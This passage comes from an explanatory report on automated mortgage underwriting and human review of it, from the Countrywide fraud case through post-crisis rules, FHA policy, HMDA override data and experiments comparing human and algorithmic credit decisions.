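O'Donnell sued in February 2012, and the federal government took up the case that October. By then Bank of America had bought Countrywide. In October 2013, after a month-long trial, a jury found the bank, Countrywide and Mairone liable for fraud. The government had shown that they sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as "investment quality" while knowing that many were not. Countrywide had reported six of the thousands of loans it knew to be defective.

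Judge Jed Rakoff set the penalty in July 2014. He began with what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid for all 28,882 loans and subtracted the amount for 11,057 that the bank said had gone through branches outside the program, which left $2.96 billion. He then multiplied by 42.81 percent, the share that the experts had found defective, and arrived at $1.27 billion. Mairone was to pay $1 million. Rakoff refused the defendants' request to set the verdict aside, calling the program "a massive and intentional fraud".

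The Second Circuit appeals court threw out both penalties on May 23, 2016. Lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under long-running contracts, and Countrywide had promised in those contracts that each loan would be of investment quality when it was delivered. The court held that when the alleged lie is a promise in a contract, the government must prove that the seller intended to deceive when it signed. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Breach of Contract Can Only Serve as the Basis for* (2016) quotes the rule that "evidence of a subsequent, willful breach cannot sustain the claim". The court did not find that the loans were good or that Countrywide had kept its promises.

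The government argued that Countrywide repeated the promise with every sale, knowing it was false. According to Midpage's *United States Ex Rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc*, a summary of the opinion, the court treated Countrywide as having made the promise once, when it signed the contracts, and found no separate false statement afterward. Orrick notes that the government had not tried to prove that Countrywide never meant to perform. The court refused to rehear the case in August 2016, and Law360 reported in November that the Justice Department had let the deadline for a further appeal pass.

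Lawyers disagreed about the result. Klass's *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary* (2016) calls it a major case for the law's ability to deal with the wrongs behind the subprime crisis. Miller's *Breach of Contract ≠ Fraud* defends it, arguing that treating broken contracts as fraud would impose liability on innocent parties. Burr & Forman's *I Meant it at the Time* treats it as settled law that a later breach of contract, even an intentional one, is not fraud by itself. Under the ruling, a lender that signs in good faith and later dismantles its checks has only broken its contract. Countrywide's contracts provided for it to buy back faulty loans, as Rakoff had noted. But a buyer can use that remedy only for defects it discovers, and Countrywide had reported almost none.

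*The Financial Crisis on Trial* (2021) finds that from 2008 to 2019 the federal government collected hundreds of billions of dollars in fines from corporations, while few executives were held accountable and no senior banker was convicted of a crime.

### Overriding a refusal and neglecting an approval

When Countrywide made exceptions, people with authority approved loans that the rules excluded. In the swim lane, CLUES continued to apply the rules, but nobody independent checked the data entered into it. A firm limit on overrides would have stopped many of the exceptions, but it would not have helped in the swim lane, where the processors were agreeing with the software. Those loans needed more human checking, by someone other than the person who had entered the data.

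Paying people for volume caused trouble in both cases, but one-sided overrides are much easier to detect. Someone who earns more when loans close has a reason to override refusals but not approvals, so nearly all her overrides will go the same way. A bank that counts overrides, as the OCC had recommended, will notice the pattern. It can also compare how exceptions perform against other loans, and according to the SEC, Countrywide's exceptions did worse. The company was unwilling to act on that information because the exceptions were winning business.

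A processor who accepts a false income leaves no such trace. If CLUES returns "accept" and she agrees, the loan enters the records as a case where person and machine agreed. A lender with an override rate of zero could still be approving large numbers of loans based on fabricated information. Finding out requires someone who earns no bonus on the loan to recheck the pay stubs and call the employers.

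Several reviewers' findings in these cases suggest that human review had some value. The reviewer on the Bear Stearns jobs recognized an absurd income, and Countrywide's quality staff flagged the swim lane's loans from the pilot onward, but neither could stop a sale. Clayton's clients owned its reports, and Countrywide's reports went to the executive whose program they criticized. Among these cases, only Washington Mutual's lawyers stopped sales, by halting the Long Beach securitizations in 2003.

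The timing is also evidence against the claim that firms tighten their control of machines as the stakes rise. In August 2007 loans were becoming harder to sell, mistakes were becoming more expensive, and Countrywide's management was calling for discipline. The division removed its underwriters anyway, because its more immediate problem was lending enough to break even. Later that year, Mairone told the manager of the swim lane that this would take $1.75 billion in loans. If the loans went bad, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would bear the loss first, and Countrywide would bear it only if they found the defects and demanded their money back.

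## How regulators and loan buyers responded to the crisis, 2008 to 2020

As borrowers defaulted, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac searched the loan files for the defects that lenders such as Countrywide had not reported. The government had put both companies under FHFA control in September 2008, so taxpayers stood behind the losses on bad loans that lenders did not buy back.

Lenders feared having to repurchase loans, so they brought a great deal of human work back into underwriting. Most of that work was checking that the file was accurate, and much less was checking whether the software had judged the risk correctly.

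### Repurchase demands

Unresolved repurchase demands peaked at $19.6 billion for Fannie Mae and $3.9 billion for Freddie Mac between 2009 and 2012, according to *FHFA Oversight of Enterprise Handling of Aged Repurchase Demands* (2014), an audit by the inspector general of their regulator, FHFA. Lenders appealed most demands and settled slowly. At the end of 2012, more than 65 percent of Fannie Mae's unresolved demands had been open for over 120 days.

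Some of the largest disputes ended in bulk settlements. In January 2013, Bank of America settled nearly all of Fannie Mae's past and future claims on nine years of lending by the bank and by lenders it later acquired (CBS News, *Bank of America reaches settlement with Fannie Mae*). The bank paid $3.55 billion in cash and agreed to buy back about 30,000 loans for $6.75 billion, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae Obtains Comprehensive Settlement of Repurchase Claims Against Major Lender* (2013).

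Inside Mortgage Finance's *New GSE Disclosures Show Lenders Bought Back Nearly Half of Repurchase Demands* reports that the two companies' repurchase demands totaled $76.4 billion and that they later withdrew 37.3 percent. A withdrawal might mean only that the lender had found a missing document. Even so, a lender that received a demand could not be sure whether the companies would later withdraw it.

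Lenders faced little risk of having to take back an ordinary loan. Goodman (2017), in *Quantifying the Tightness of Mortgage Credit and Assessing Policy Actions*, reports that lenders had to take back about 2 percent of Fannie Mae's standard 30-year loans with full documentation made in 2007, the worst year. The rate was much higher for loans with less documentation or unusual terms, and these figures exclude the bulk settlements.

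A 2 percent risk of repurchase can still change how a lender behaves. Suppose a lender earns $3,000 on each loan and loses $60,000 on each one it has to buy back. At 2 percent, repurchases cost it an average of $1,200 a loan, or 40 percent of its profit. A loan like the nurse's, for 85 percent of the home's value, also needed mortgage insurance, which added another risk. If the insurer found a violation, it could cancel the policy, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would automatically require the lender to buy back the loan.

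### Stricter limits and slower closings

Lenders protected themselves partly with "overlays", which are requirements stricter than the loan buyer's. In Goodman's example, Fannie Mae would accept a credit score of 620 but the lender required 660. The gap was wider for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Reform Initiatives Hold Promise* (2014) reports that the FHA could insure loans to borrowers with scores as low as 580, while most of its lenders required 640. About 13 million people had scores between 580 and 640.

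An overlay works like a high-side override, since the lender turns down applicants whom the software would accept. But the lender does this by adding a second rule to the software's, so no underwriter has to look at the applicant and find a reason for doubt. A nurse with a score of 650 fails that rule however good the rest of her file is.

Between 2001 and 2015, the number of loans to borrowers with credit scores above 700 fell by 1.4 percent, and the number to borrowers with scores below 660 fell by 64.9 percent. Goodman estimates that if lending had fallen by 1.4 percent in every group, lenders would have made another 1.1 million loans in 2015. Goodman acknowledges that this estimate is probably too high, because some people with weak credit may have lost interest in buying after watching friends lose their homes.

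Lenders also spent far more time on the loans they did make. Goodman cites industry figures showing that an underwriter handled about 180 applications a month in 2002 and about 34 in 2015, or roughly one hour per loan in 2002 and five in 2015. Some of the change may be due to lenders cutting staff more slowly than applications fell, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain that way alone.

Foote and colleagues find that refinancing processing times also rose sharply after 2007. They suggest that repurchase demands made lenders follow the two companies' policies more carefully and that new disclosure rules added to the delay, though they say the question needs more research. Refinancing was still about 10 business days faster than before 1995.

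This is the best evidence so far for the claim that firms tighten control after costly failures, because people did examine individual files more closely. But they were looking for errors that could force the lender to buy a loan back, and Goodman describes lenders spending an "inordinate amount of time" making sure that loans had none. If the nurse's income was correct but the software had underestimated the risk of a 42 percent debt-to-income ratio, the buyer would normally bear the loss. Her underwriter could therefore spend five hours on the file without having any reason to question the model.

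### A legal test that software could satisfy

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it illegal to give someone a mortgage without checking that they could afford it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote the detailed ability-to-repay rule, which took effect in January 2014. The rule requires a lender to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay the loan, based on verified information about the borrower's income or assets, debts and other circumstances. If the lender does not, the borrower can sue for damages that include up to three years of interest and fees, and can also raise the violation as a defense against foreclosure.

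A lender could avoid most of this legal risk by making a "qualified mortgage". Such a loan could not have features like interest-only payments or a balance that grew over time, and its fees had to stay below a cap. Under the ordinary definition, the borrower's debt-to-income ratio could not exceed 43 percent. If a qualified mortgage's interest rate was not unusually high, the law treated the lender as having met the ability-to-repay requirement, and the borrower could not argue otherwise.

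The Bureau added a temporary exception because it feared that a firm limit would cut off too much lending while the market was weak. A loan that was eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could be a qualified mortgage even if the ratio was above 43 percent. The lender did not have to sell the loan. It could rely on a favorable result from Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector to show that the loan was eligible, as long as it had entered accurate information and met the result's conditions.

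An extra $100 a month on the nurse's car loan would raise her debt-to-income ratio from 42 to 43.3 percent, just over the ordinary limit. If her lender underwrote the loan by its own methods and it met neither Fannie Mae's nor Freddie Mac's standards, the lender might have to defend its judgment in court. An "Approve/Eligible" from Desktop Underwriter would give it legal protection. Congress had asked for a lender's good-faith judgment, but for these loans a recommendation from proprietary software could replace much of that judgment. The lender remained responsible for the facts it entered.

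Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, cite research finding that the ability-to-repay rule reduced lending to borrowers with high debt-to-income ratios but did little to prevent defaults. That fits the older finding that the ratio predicts default only weakly. Because of the exception, the limit mattered most for loans the two companies would not buy.

In December 2020 the Bureau replaced the 43 percent limit with a test based on price. Most loans now pass if their annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark for similar loans. If the benchmark is 6.5 percent, the loan's rate must be below 8.75 percent. The temporary exception ended when the new test became mandatory in October 2022.

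An "Approve/Eligible" result therefore no longer makes a loan a qualified mortgage. The lender must still consider and verify the borrower's income and debts, but the Bureau lets it do so by following specified parts of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guides. Statistical models influence the new test indirectly, because lenders usually set loan prices partly by credit score.

### The FHA's manual review rule

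The FHA's response came closest to a direct order to bring back human underwriters. The agency is part of HUD and often serves borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. Lenders have to run nearly all FHA loans through a scorecard called TOTAL (Technology Open To Approved Lenders). They access it through an automated underwriting system such as Desktop Underwriter, so the FHA's model assesses the borrower whichever system the lender uses.

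TOTAL returns "accept" or "refer". After an "accept", the FHA will normally insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, according to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*. The lender also needs fewer documents. After a "refer", an underwriter authorized by the FHA must assess the borrower and decide. In either case, an underwriter must review the appraisal, according to the FHA's user guide, and the lender remains accountable for following the agency's rules.

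HUD also forbids lenders from approving or denying a loan "based solely" on TOTAL's assessment. In practice, an "accept" settles the question of the borrower's credit risk unless someone finds a problem with the facts or the property.

HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05*, issued on January 31, 2013, required a person rather than software to underwrite any FHA loan for which the borrower's credit score was below 620 and debt-to-income ratio was above 43 percent. The rule covered applications that received an FHA case number on or after April 1, 2013. If the TOTAL software returned "accept" for such a loan, the lender had to downgrade the result to "refer".

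The letter also made an individual underwriter answerable for the decision. Lenders normally recorded an identification number for the software on the loan documents. For these loans, they had to record the underwriter's identification number and signature instead. If the borrower's debts exceeded the usual benchmarks, the underwriter had to write down what compensated for this and attach evidence.

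The underwriter's discretion was also limited. In related rules for manual underwriting, HUD listed the compensating factors that could justify a higher ratio and barred underwriters from using them for borrowers with scores below 580. An underwriter could not approve a high ratio for a borrower with a score of 570, even if she was convinced the borrower could manage it.

The manual review rule made little difference in its first two years because lenders made very few of the loans it covered. They feared claims over errors and worried about how the FHA compared them with one another. The FHA could expel a lender whose early default rate was more than twice the average, and a lender that served riskier borrowers was more likely to exceed that limit. In August 2015 the FHA began to account for the riskiness of each lender's borrowers in this comparison. It withdrew the manual review rule effective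 August 22, 2016, according to LexBlog.

### What happened when the rule ended

This created a useful natural experiment. From one month to the next, software could again approve borrowers whom a person had been required to assess. TOTAL did not change in any major way, and the rule had never applied to borrowers with scores above 620.

Gao and colleagues compared lending in the year before the change with lending in the year after. Before August 2016, about 8 to 9 percent of FHA loans to borrowers with scores below 620 had debt-to-income ratios above 43 percent. The share rose to 23 percent within two months and to nearly 37 percent within five. It did not change suddenly among borrowers with higher scores.

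Some of these borrowers would have taken a smaller loan under the old rule, so the jump overstates the number of additional loans. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues estimated how many loans low-score borrowers would have taken at each debt-to-income ratio if the rule had stayed. They started with the pattern before the change and added the shift among higher-score borrowers. They then subtracted the loans that disappeared just below 43 percent from those that appeared above it. By this estimate, ending the rule increased lending to low-score borrowers by 10.3 percent.

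About 5.9 percent of loans fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Among comparable loans, the rate for those released from manual review did not change by a statistically significant amount relative to the others. This was also true where unemployment had risen most, and over a longer period that included the pandemic.

The FHA still took on more risk, because it was insuring a larger number of risky loans. Gao and colleagues calculate that the change raised the agency's average delinquency rate by 1.61 percent, or from 5.9 to about 6.0 in every 100 loans. The FHA could have covered the cost by raising its annual premium by 0.0182 percentage points, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan.

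Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra lending. The data may already describe most of these borrowers well enough that an underwriter has little to add. Lenders may also have felt safer approving a loan when the FHA's own algorithm had accepted it. They had reason to worry, because the government was suing FHA lenders under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover triple its losses on claims it proves were knowingly false. Goodman puts the resulting settlements at close to $5 billion. Banks, which Gao and colleagues expected to worry more about regulators, increased their lending to low-score borrowers by 16 percent, compared with 11 percent at nonbank lenders.

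Fear of the government can explain why lenders made more loans, but not why defaults stayed level. If underwriters had been catching bad risks that the data missed, loans of the same type should have defaulted more often once the reviews stopped. The finding that they didn't is consistent with Freddie Mac's contest of the 1990s, and it comes from academics who had no underwriting system to promote.

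The study shows little about what people contribute on loans that TOTAL refers to human underwriters, because loans could skip manual underwriting only if the software accepted them. The result also does not extend to document and appraisal checks, which lenders still performed. The comparison depends on the fairly small number of high-ratio loans that underwriters had approved under the old rule.

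Lending rose by about 11 percent for white borrowers but 1 percent for Black borrowers, and by 14 percent for higher-income borrowers but 4 percent for lower-income ones. Using a model, Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the racial gap to lenders' approvals and the rest to differences in demand for larger loans.

### The partial return of 2019

The FHA later became concerned about how far its lending had shifted. In a notice of March 14, the FHA (2019) reported that almost a quarter of the home-purchase loans it insured in the 2018 fiscal year had debt-to-income ratios above 50 percent, the highest share since 2000. The average credit score, 670, was the lowest since 2008. The FHA said that ending the manual review rule had "contributed to the significant increase" in higher-risk loans. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings, since the FHA was concerned about the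 number of risky loans and the study found no change in how often each type went bad.

For applications that received a case number on or after March 18, 2019, TOTAL resumed sending some of these loans to underwriters. The FHA changed the scorecard to respond to combinations of risks rather than restoring a fixed, public rule. RealTrends (2019) noted that the FHA had not identified the precise combinations. Gao and colleagues find that the change had a small effect on lending to the group covered by the old rule.

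When an automated system marked a loan "refer", meaning that it needed manual underwriting, the lender did not always consider it further. Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders* reports that many smaller institutions refused to underwrite manually because the resulting loans were harder to sell. For their borrowers, "refer" was effectively a refusal. Analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019) expected that many of the flagged loans would never receive FHA insurance.

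The episode is still a good example of system-level review by people with the authority to act on what they found. FHA officials saw the mix of loans change nationwide, decided that the total risk was too high, and changed the software before widespread defaults forced them to.

### Relief from warranties returns

Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHFA had concluded that lenders had become too cautious for fear of having to buy back loans. In September 2012 they announced a new framework for loans sold from January 2013. If the borrower made 36 monthly payments on time, the lender was released from most of its promises about the borrower's credit and the property. Promises about matters such as fraud and legal compliance lasted for the life of the loan. The framework was meant to hold lenders responsible for their own mistakes, which Goodman compares to manufacturing defects, but not for a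 borrower's later bad luck.

In exchange, the two companies would check loans sooner. They had mostly waited until a loan defaulted to review it, so a lender could repeat a mistake for years before learning of it. Under the new framework, they reviewed a sample of loans, some chosen at random and some for their risk, generally 30 to 120 days after purchase.

FHFA OIG's *FHFA's Representation and Warranty Framework* (2014) reports that neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac had the software the framework relied on in place when it began. Fannie Mae put one new tool, which assessed appraisals, into use before its own model reviewers had finished examining it. The inspector general also criticized the FHFA's choice of 36 months. Freddie Mac's analysis had favored 48, and the FHFA had not validated either company's figures.

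Researchers at the Urban Institute, where Goodman worked, replied that the shorter period carried very little risk. In HousingWire's *Incomplete OIG report overstates the risks of FHFA sunset plan*, they reported that of the more than 36 million standard loans the two companies had bought over the boom and bust, fewer than 2,500 had been up to date after 36 months and later gone back to the lender. That is a strong answer on the length of the period, but it does not address the inspector general's other concern, that the companies were giving up a remedy before they had a reliable way to find defects early.

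The framework became more generous to lenders over time. From July 2014, a lender could also get relief once a loan passed a quality-control review, and by early 2016 a neutral third party could settle repurchase disputes.

### Day 1 Certainty

At the end of 2016, Fannie Mae stopped making lenders wait to be released from certain promises about their loans. Under a program called Day 1 Certainty, it waived those promises as soon as the lender made the loan, provided that software had confirmed the facts. According to Goodman, the lender no longer had to vouch for the borrower's income, assets and employment if Fannie Mae could verify them automatically. Fannie Mae also waived the promise about the appraisal if the appraisal came close enough to its own automated estimate of the home's value. On some refinancings, it required no property inspection and still released the lender from responsibility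 for the home's value and condition.

A lender that relies on the nurse's pay stubs is still liable if she forged them. If the software instead confirms her income of $7,500 a month from an outside record, and the program's conditions are met, Fannie Mae takes the risk that the figure is wrong. The lender gets no such waiver for relying on an experienced underwriter, who might be just as good at spotting a false pay stub.

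The relief lenders received in the 1990s covered the software's judgment of risk. Day 1 Certainty extended it to the facts the software relied on. Checking those facts had been the main job left to people after an "accept". There was a good case for the change, because at Countrywide the employee who checked a borrower's income had also entered it and earned a bonus when the loan closed. Payroll records from outside the lender avoid that conflict of interest.

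An automatic check can confirm only what is in its data. A payroll record may correctly show a nurse's salary but not that her hospital is about to close. A mistake in a widely used data source would also affect many lenders at once, as mistakes in a shared model do.

Better data also changed what the software would approve. Rahman explains that Fannie Mae had placed restrictions in Desktop Underwriter on applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 45 percent, because false and missing information from the boom years had made their risk hard to estimate. Neither applicants nor lenders could see these restrictions. Only about half of applications above that ratio received a favorable recommendation, roughly half the rate for applicants with lower ratios. Fannie Mae removed the restrictions in July 2017, as the quality of its data improved, and the approval rates became similar.

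Rahman also finds that mortgage approvals rose less after the update in counties with more loan officers per applicant. One explanation is that staff there had already been helping good applicants get loans that the software would not recommend. This evidence is indirect because it compares counties rather than individual decisions, but it suggests that the human contribution was larger than the FHA study alone would imply.

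By 2020, checking the basic facts of a standard loan had shifted substantially toward data checks before closing and sample audits soon afterward. The shift was smaller for facts that no database held, which the lender's promises still covered. But *Representations and Warranties* points out that the nonbank lenders that returned after the crisis had little of their own money at risk in future repurchase claims. A buyer that may not be able to collect from the lender has good reason to confirm a borrower's income before it buys the loan.

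## How often people overrule the systems, and with what result, 2018 to 2025

For more than twenty years before 2018, outsiders had little evidence of how often lenders departed from the software's recommendation. Since 2018, rules under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act have required most lenders to report each system's recommendation alongside their own decision. Lenders that made fewer than 500 mortgages in each of the two previous years are exempt.

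In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential version of these data for 2018 and 2019. They began with nearly 15 million applications to buy or refinance a home and left out any that the borrower had withdrawn or not completed. They then kept only those for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate loans that had gone through Desktop Underwriter, Loan Product Advisor or the FHA's TOTAL scorecard, which left almost 9 million.

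Desktop Underwriter had assessed 63 percent of the 30-year applications, Loan Product Advisor 14 percent and TOTAL 11 percent. These shares include the largest loans, which were later set aside. Lenders have continued to rely on the two main systems. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that these two handled about two thirds of new mortgages in 2023.

### Nine disagreements in a hundred

Lenders denied 6.9 percent of the applications that a system had accepted and approved about 40 percent of those it had not accepted. For a typical 1,000 applications, these rates give the following results.

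| | Lender approved | Lender denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accepted | 871 | 65 | 936 |
| System did not accept | 25 | 39 | 64 |

The lender and the software disagreed on 90 of the 1,000, or 9 percent. In 65 of those cases, the lender turned down an applicant the software had accepted. Lenders turned down 104 people in all, so most refusals came from something the lender added to the software's assessment. An "accept" still nearly always led to a loan.

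A lender that refuses an applicant the software accepted often does so for reasons other than an underwriter's opinion of the risk. It may be unable to confirm her income, or the appraisal may come in low, so that the facts have changed since the software rated them. It may also refuse her under one of its overlays, without anyone reading the file. The data do not separate these cases from those in which a person looked at an accepted file and thought the software was wrong. Such disagreements must be rarer than 65 in 1,000, and perhaps much rarer.

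The figures also leave out some human influence. If a loan officer persuades an applicant to pay off her car loan so that the system will accept her, the case is recorded as agreement between the officer and the system. Loan officers can also discourage people with low scores from applying.

Approvals against the system are easier to interpret as human judgment, since an underwriter might accept a good explanation for an old missed payment. But Bhutta and colleagues count any result short of "accept/eligible" as a denial by the system, even if the loan was safe enough but broke a program's eligibility rules. A bank that planned to keep such a loan could approve it without disputing the software's assessment of the borrower.

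The largest loans were the least likely to go through a system. Lenders reported no automated result for 42 percent of jumbo loan applications, compared with 6 percent of applications for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy. This fits the claim that firms control machines more closely as the stakes rise, but lenders also have less to gain from using the software on a jumbo loan, because following it brings them no guaranteed buyer and no relief from their warranties. Since the amount at risk and the reward for following the software change at the same loan size, these figures cannot show which matters more. Lenders did use the systems when their own money was at risk, as 77 percent of the loans they kept had gone through one.

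### How much of the racial gap comes from the software

Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues measured how far this gap shrank when they compared applicants with the same system recommendation. They then narrowed the comparison to applicants who also had similar credit scores, debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and incomes and had applied to the same lender. The table gives the difference from the denial rate for white applicants, in percentage points.

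| | No adjustment | Same system recommendation | Similar on other reported facts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic applicants | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian applicants | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The system's recommendation accounts for slightly more than half of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants. Always following the software would not necessarily have halved the gap, however. The systems declined to accept 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white ones, so the gap would still have been almost 9 points. Lenders would have refused fewer applicants in both groups, because they were stricter than the software with everyone.

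The software does not use race, but it does use savings and credit scores, which averaged 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues point out that such differences may result from discrimination elsewhere, for instance in hiring. A system that treats equal files equally will still carry those differences into its decisions.

The remaining 2-point gap, which comes from both kinds of override, could reflect discrimination by lenders. Among otherwise similar applicants, lenders were 1.8 points more likely to deny Black applicants whom the system had accepted, and 3.0 points more likely to deny those it had not accepted. The Justice Department had alleged the same pattern at Deposit Guaranty, on a far larger scale. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points, so 2 points is a large improvement.

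Bhutta and colleagues use the software's recommendations to argue that even 2 points overstates unequal treatment. Black applicants were 1.5 points less likely to get an "accept" than white applicants who looked identical in the reported data. Since the software is not given the applicant's race, the gap must come from information missing from those data, such as how much the applicant had in the bank. Lenders had that information too, and some applied stricter standards to it than the software did.

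To test this, the economists ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied white applicants with similar files. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants tended to have larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants, with a correlation of 0.63. The gap averaged 3.8 points among the strictest third and 0.7 among the most lenient third.

This is suggestive but not decisive. A lender that refuses more of the applicants the software accepted also has more opportunities to refuse them unfairly, so the two measures could rise together even if discrimination explained the gap. The argument is also weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the software showed almost no unexplained gap. Lenders attributed many of their extra refusals in these groups to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, which a helpful loan officer can often fix. In a federal survey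 of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. If lenders still treat applicants unequally, the difference may lie more in how much help they give with documents than in how they judge risk.

### The Markup and the missing credit scores

The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, reached a much harsher conclusion in 2021. Its reporters analyzed more than 2 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans, holding 17 factors constant. Lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70 percent for Native American applicants, 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40 percent for Latino applicants.

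The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores and government-backed loans. The reporters could not have included the scores, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes them from the public data, in part because the industry lobbied for this, citing borrowers' privacy. The Bureau also removes the systems' recommendations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had warned it in 2014 that publishing these could let outsiders reverse-engineer the software.

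The confidential data suggest that the industry was largely right about the scores. In a somewhat wider sample, Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap of 8.4 percentage points between Black and white applicants' denial rates when they controlled only for the facts lenders reported before 2018. Adding credit scores alone reduced the gap to 5.0 points. For purchase loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, the closest match to The Markup's sample, the gap with all the controls was 1.5 points and the average denial rate was 5.1 percent. That makes Black applicants roughly 30 percent more likely to be denied, rather than 80 percent as The Markup estimated.

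Credit scores do not remove the entire gap, and researchers differ over how much the remainder matters. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used nearly all US applications and the same newly reported facts, and described the remaining disparities as "economically meaningful". Both descriptions can be fair, because two percentage points is small next to the original gap of nine but amounts to about 13,500 of the 676,000 Black applicants in Bhutta and colleagues' sample.

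It is also unclear whether less human contact would help. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes research in which lenders that dealt with applicants in person rejected minorities about 6 percent more often than other comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. That research also lacked credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues, who included the scores, found that the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online "fintech" lenders than elsewhere.

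The Markup also described one refusal that people reversed. The lender loanDepot turned down Crystal Marie McDaniels, who was buying a house in Charlotte, North Carolina. Her real estate agent pressed her case and her employer sent several emails. At about 8 p.m. the day before the original closing date, the lender told her she was cleared to close. She never learned what had changed. The company denied that race had played any part.

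### Whether stricter lenders made better loans

Human discretion can also be judged by loan performance. For mortgages, the best recent evidence comes from comparing lenders. Bhutta and colleagues matched 48 lenders to the records of FHA and Veterans Administration loans in Ginnie Mae securities. Stricter lenders had fewer borrowers fall 60 days behind within a year. The relationship was weaker but still held among loans with similar credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios.

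The lenders' extra refusals therefore seem to have been better than random, because refusing applicants at random would not have improved the loans that remained. The refusals may still not have been worthwhile, since each one denied a loan to an applicant who might have repaid, and the government carried most of the risk on these loans. The comparison also does not show whether the benefit came from an underwriter's judgment or from a fixed overlay that software could apply just as well.

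Separating the two would require a lender to assign mortgage applications randomly to people or software. The closest experiments concern other kinds of credit.

### People against software on car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports such an experiment at one of the ten largest American auto lenders. In 2013 the company introduced an automated system alongside its human underwriters, and each application had an even chance of going to either. About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships produced 140,000 loans.

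The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more profit than the underwriters' loans, which earned 26.4 percent. They were also 1.6 percentage points (6.8 percent) less likely to default, and their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than Freddie Mac's 1990s contest, in which a lender's staff had already screened every loan. But these results are per loan, and a lender that asks for higher rates may make fewer loans.

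The underwriters did worst where they had a reason to bend the rules. Car dealers send each application to several lenders, which compete for the loan. This lender required an exception and a higher rate for risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win the loan could offer a better price just below that limit. The borrowers the underwriters approved there were riskier than usual, and the underwriters charged them less than the software did. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points, or 38 percent, lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'. Some of the software's advantage therefore came from the underwriters' eagerness to make loans, which a lender could also address by changing how it pays or supervises them.

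The underwriters' skill mattered too. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025) reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk auto loans, but that the underwriters' results fell sharply on riskier and more complicated ones. In mortgage lending, software usually approves the easy files and people get the hard ones. If mortgage underwriters resemble these auto-loan underwriters, lenders are giving people the loans on which they do worst relative to software.

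The auto underwriters, however, worked in place of the software, while a mortgage underwriter who receives a "refer" has its result and can look for facts the software lacked.

### Letting lenders adjust the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested that kind of combination on trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. Many suppliers had to attach Credit2B's report when they asked their managers to approve a credit line, which made it awkward to depart from the recommended limit.

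On November 30, 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Moving it also changed the limit in the report, so suppliers who disagreed with the model still had a report that matched their decision. The instructions told them to use their expertise and private information. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's limits than the others did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the control group. All of the improvement came from private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. For better-known customers, discretion made no measurable difference. When several suppliers competed for the same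 customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also won more sales.

The trial lasted only three months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Credit scores are also an odd measure of success in a test of whether people can improve on a credit score. Still, the pattern is plausible. A supplier who speaks to a small customer every week may know that it has just lost its largest contract. Mortgage underwriters rarely know applicants that well, and they have detailed files on most of them. They are more likely to resemble the suppliers whose discretion added nothing, except when an applicant has an unusual income or a short credit history.

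How a lender introduces the software may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations. Mortgage lenders have mostly had reasons to encourage agreement instead, since following the system reduces their liability and helps them in fair-lending examinations.

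### When the pandemic made the data out of date

All of these comparisons took place in fairly normal times. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) examined what happened to American car loans when COVID-19 suddenly changed borrowers' circumstances. Auto lenders that sell their loans to public investors must report whether software or a person underwrote each one.

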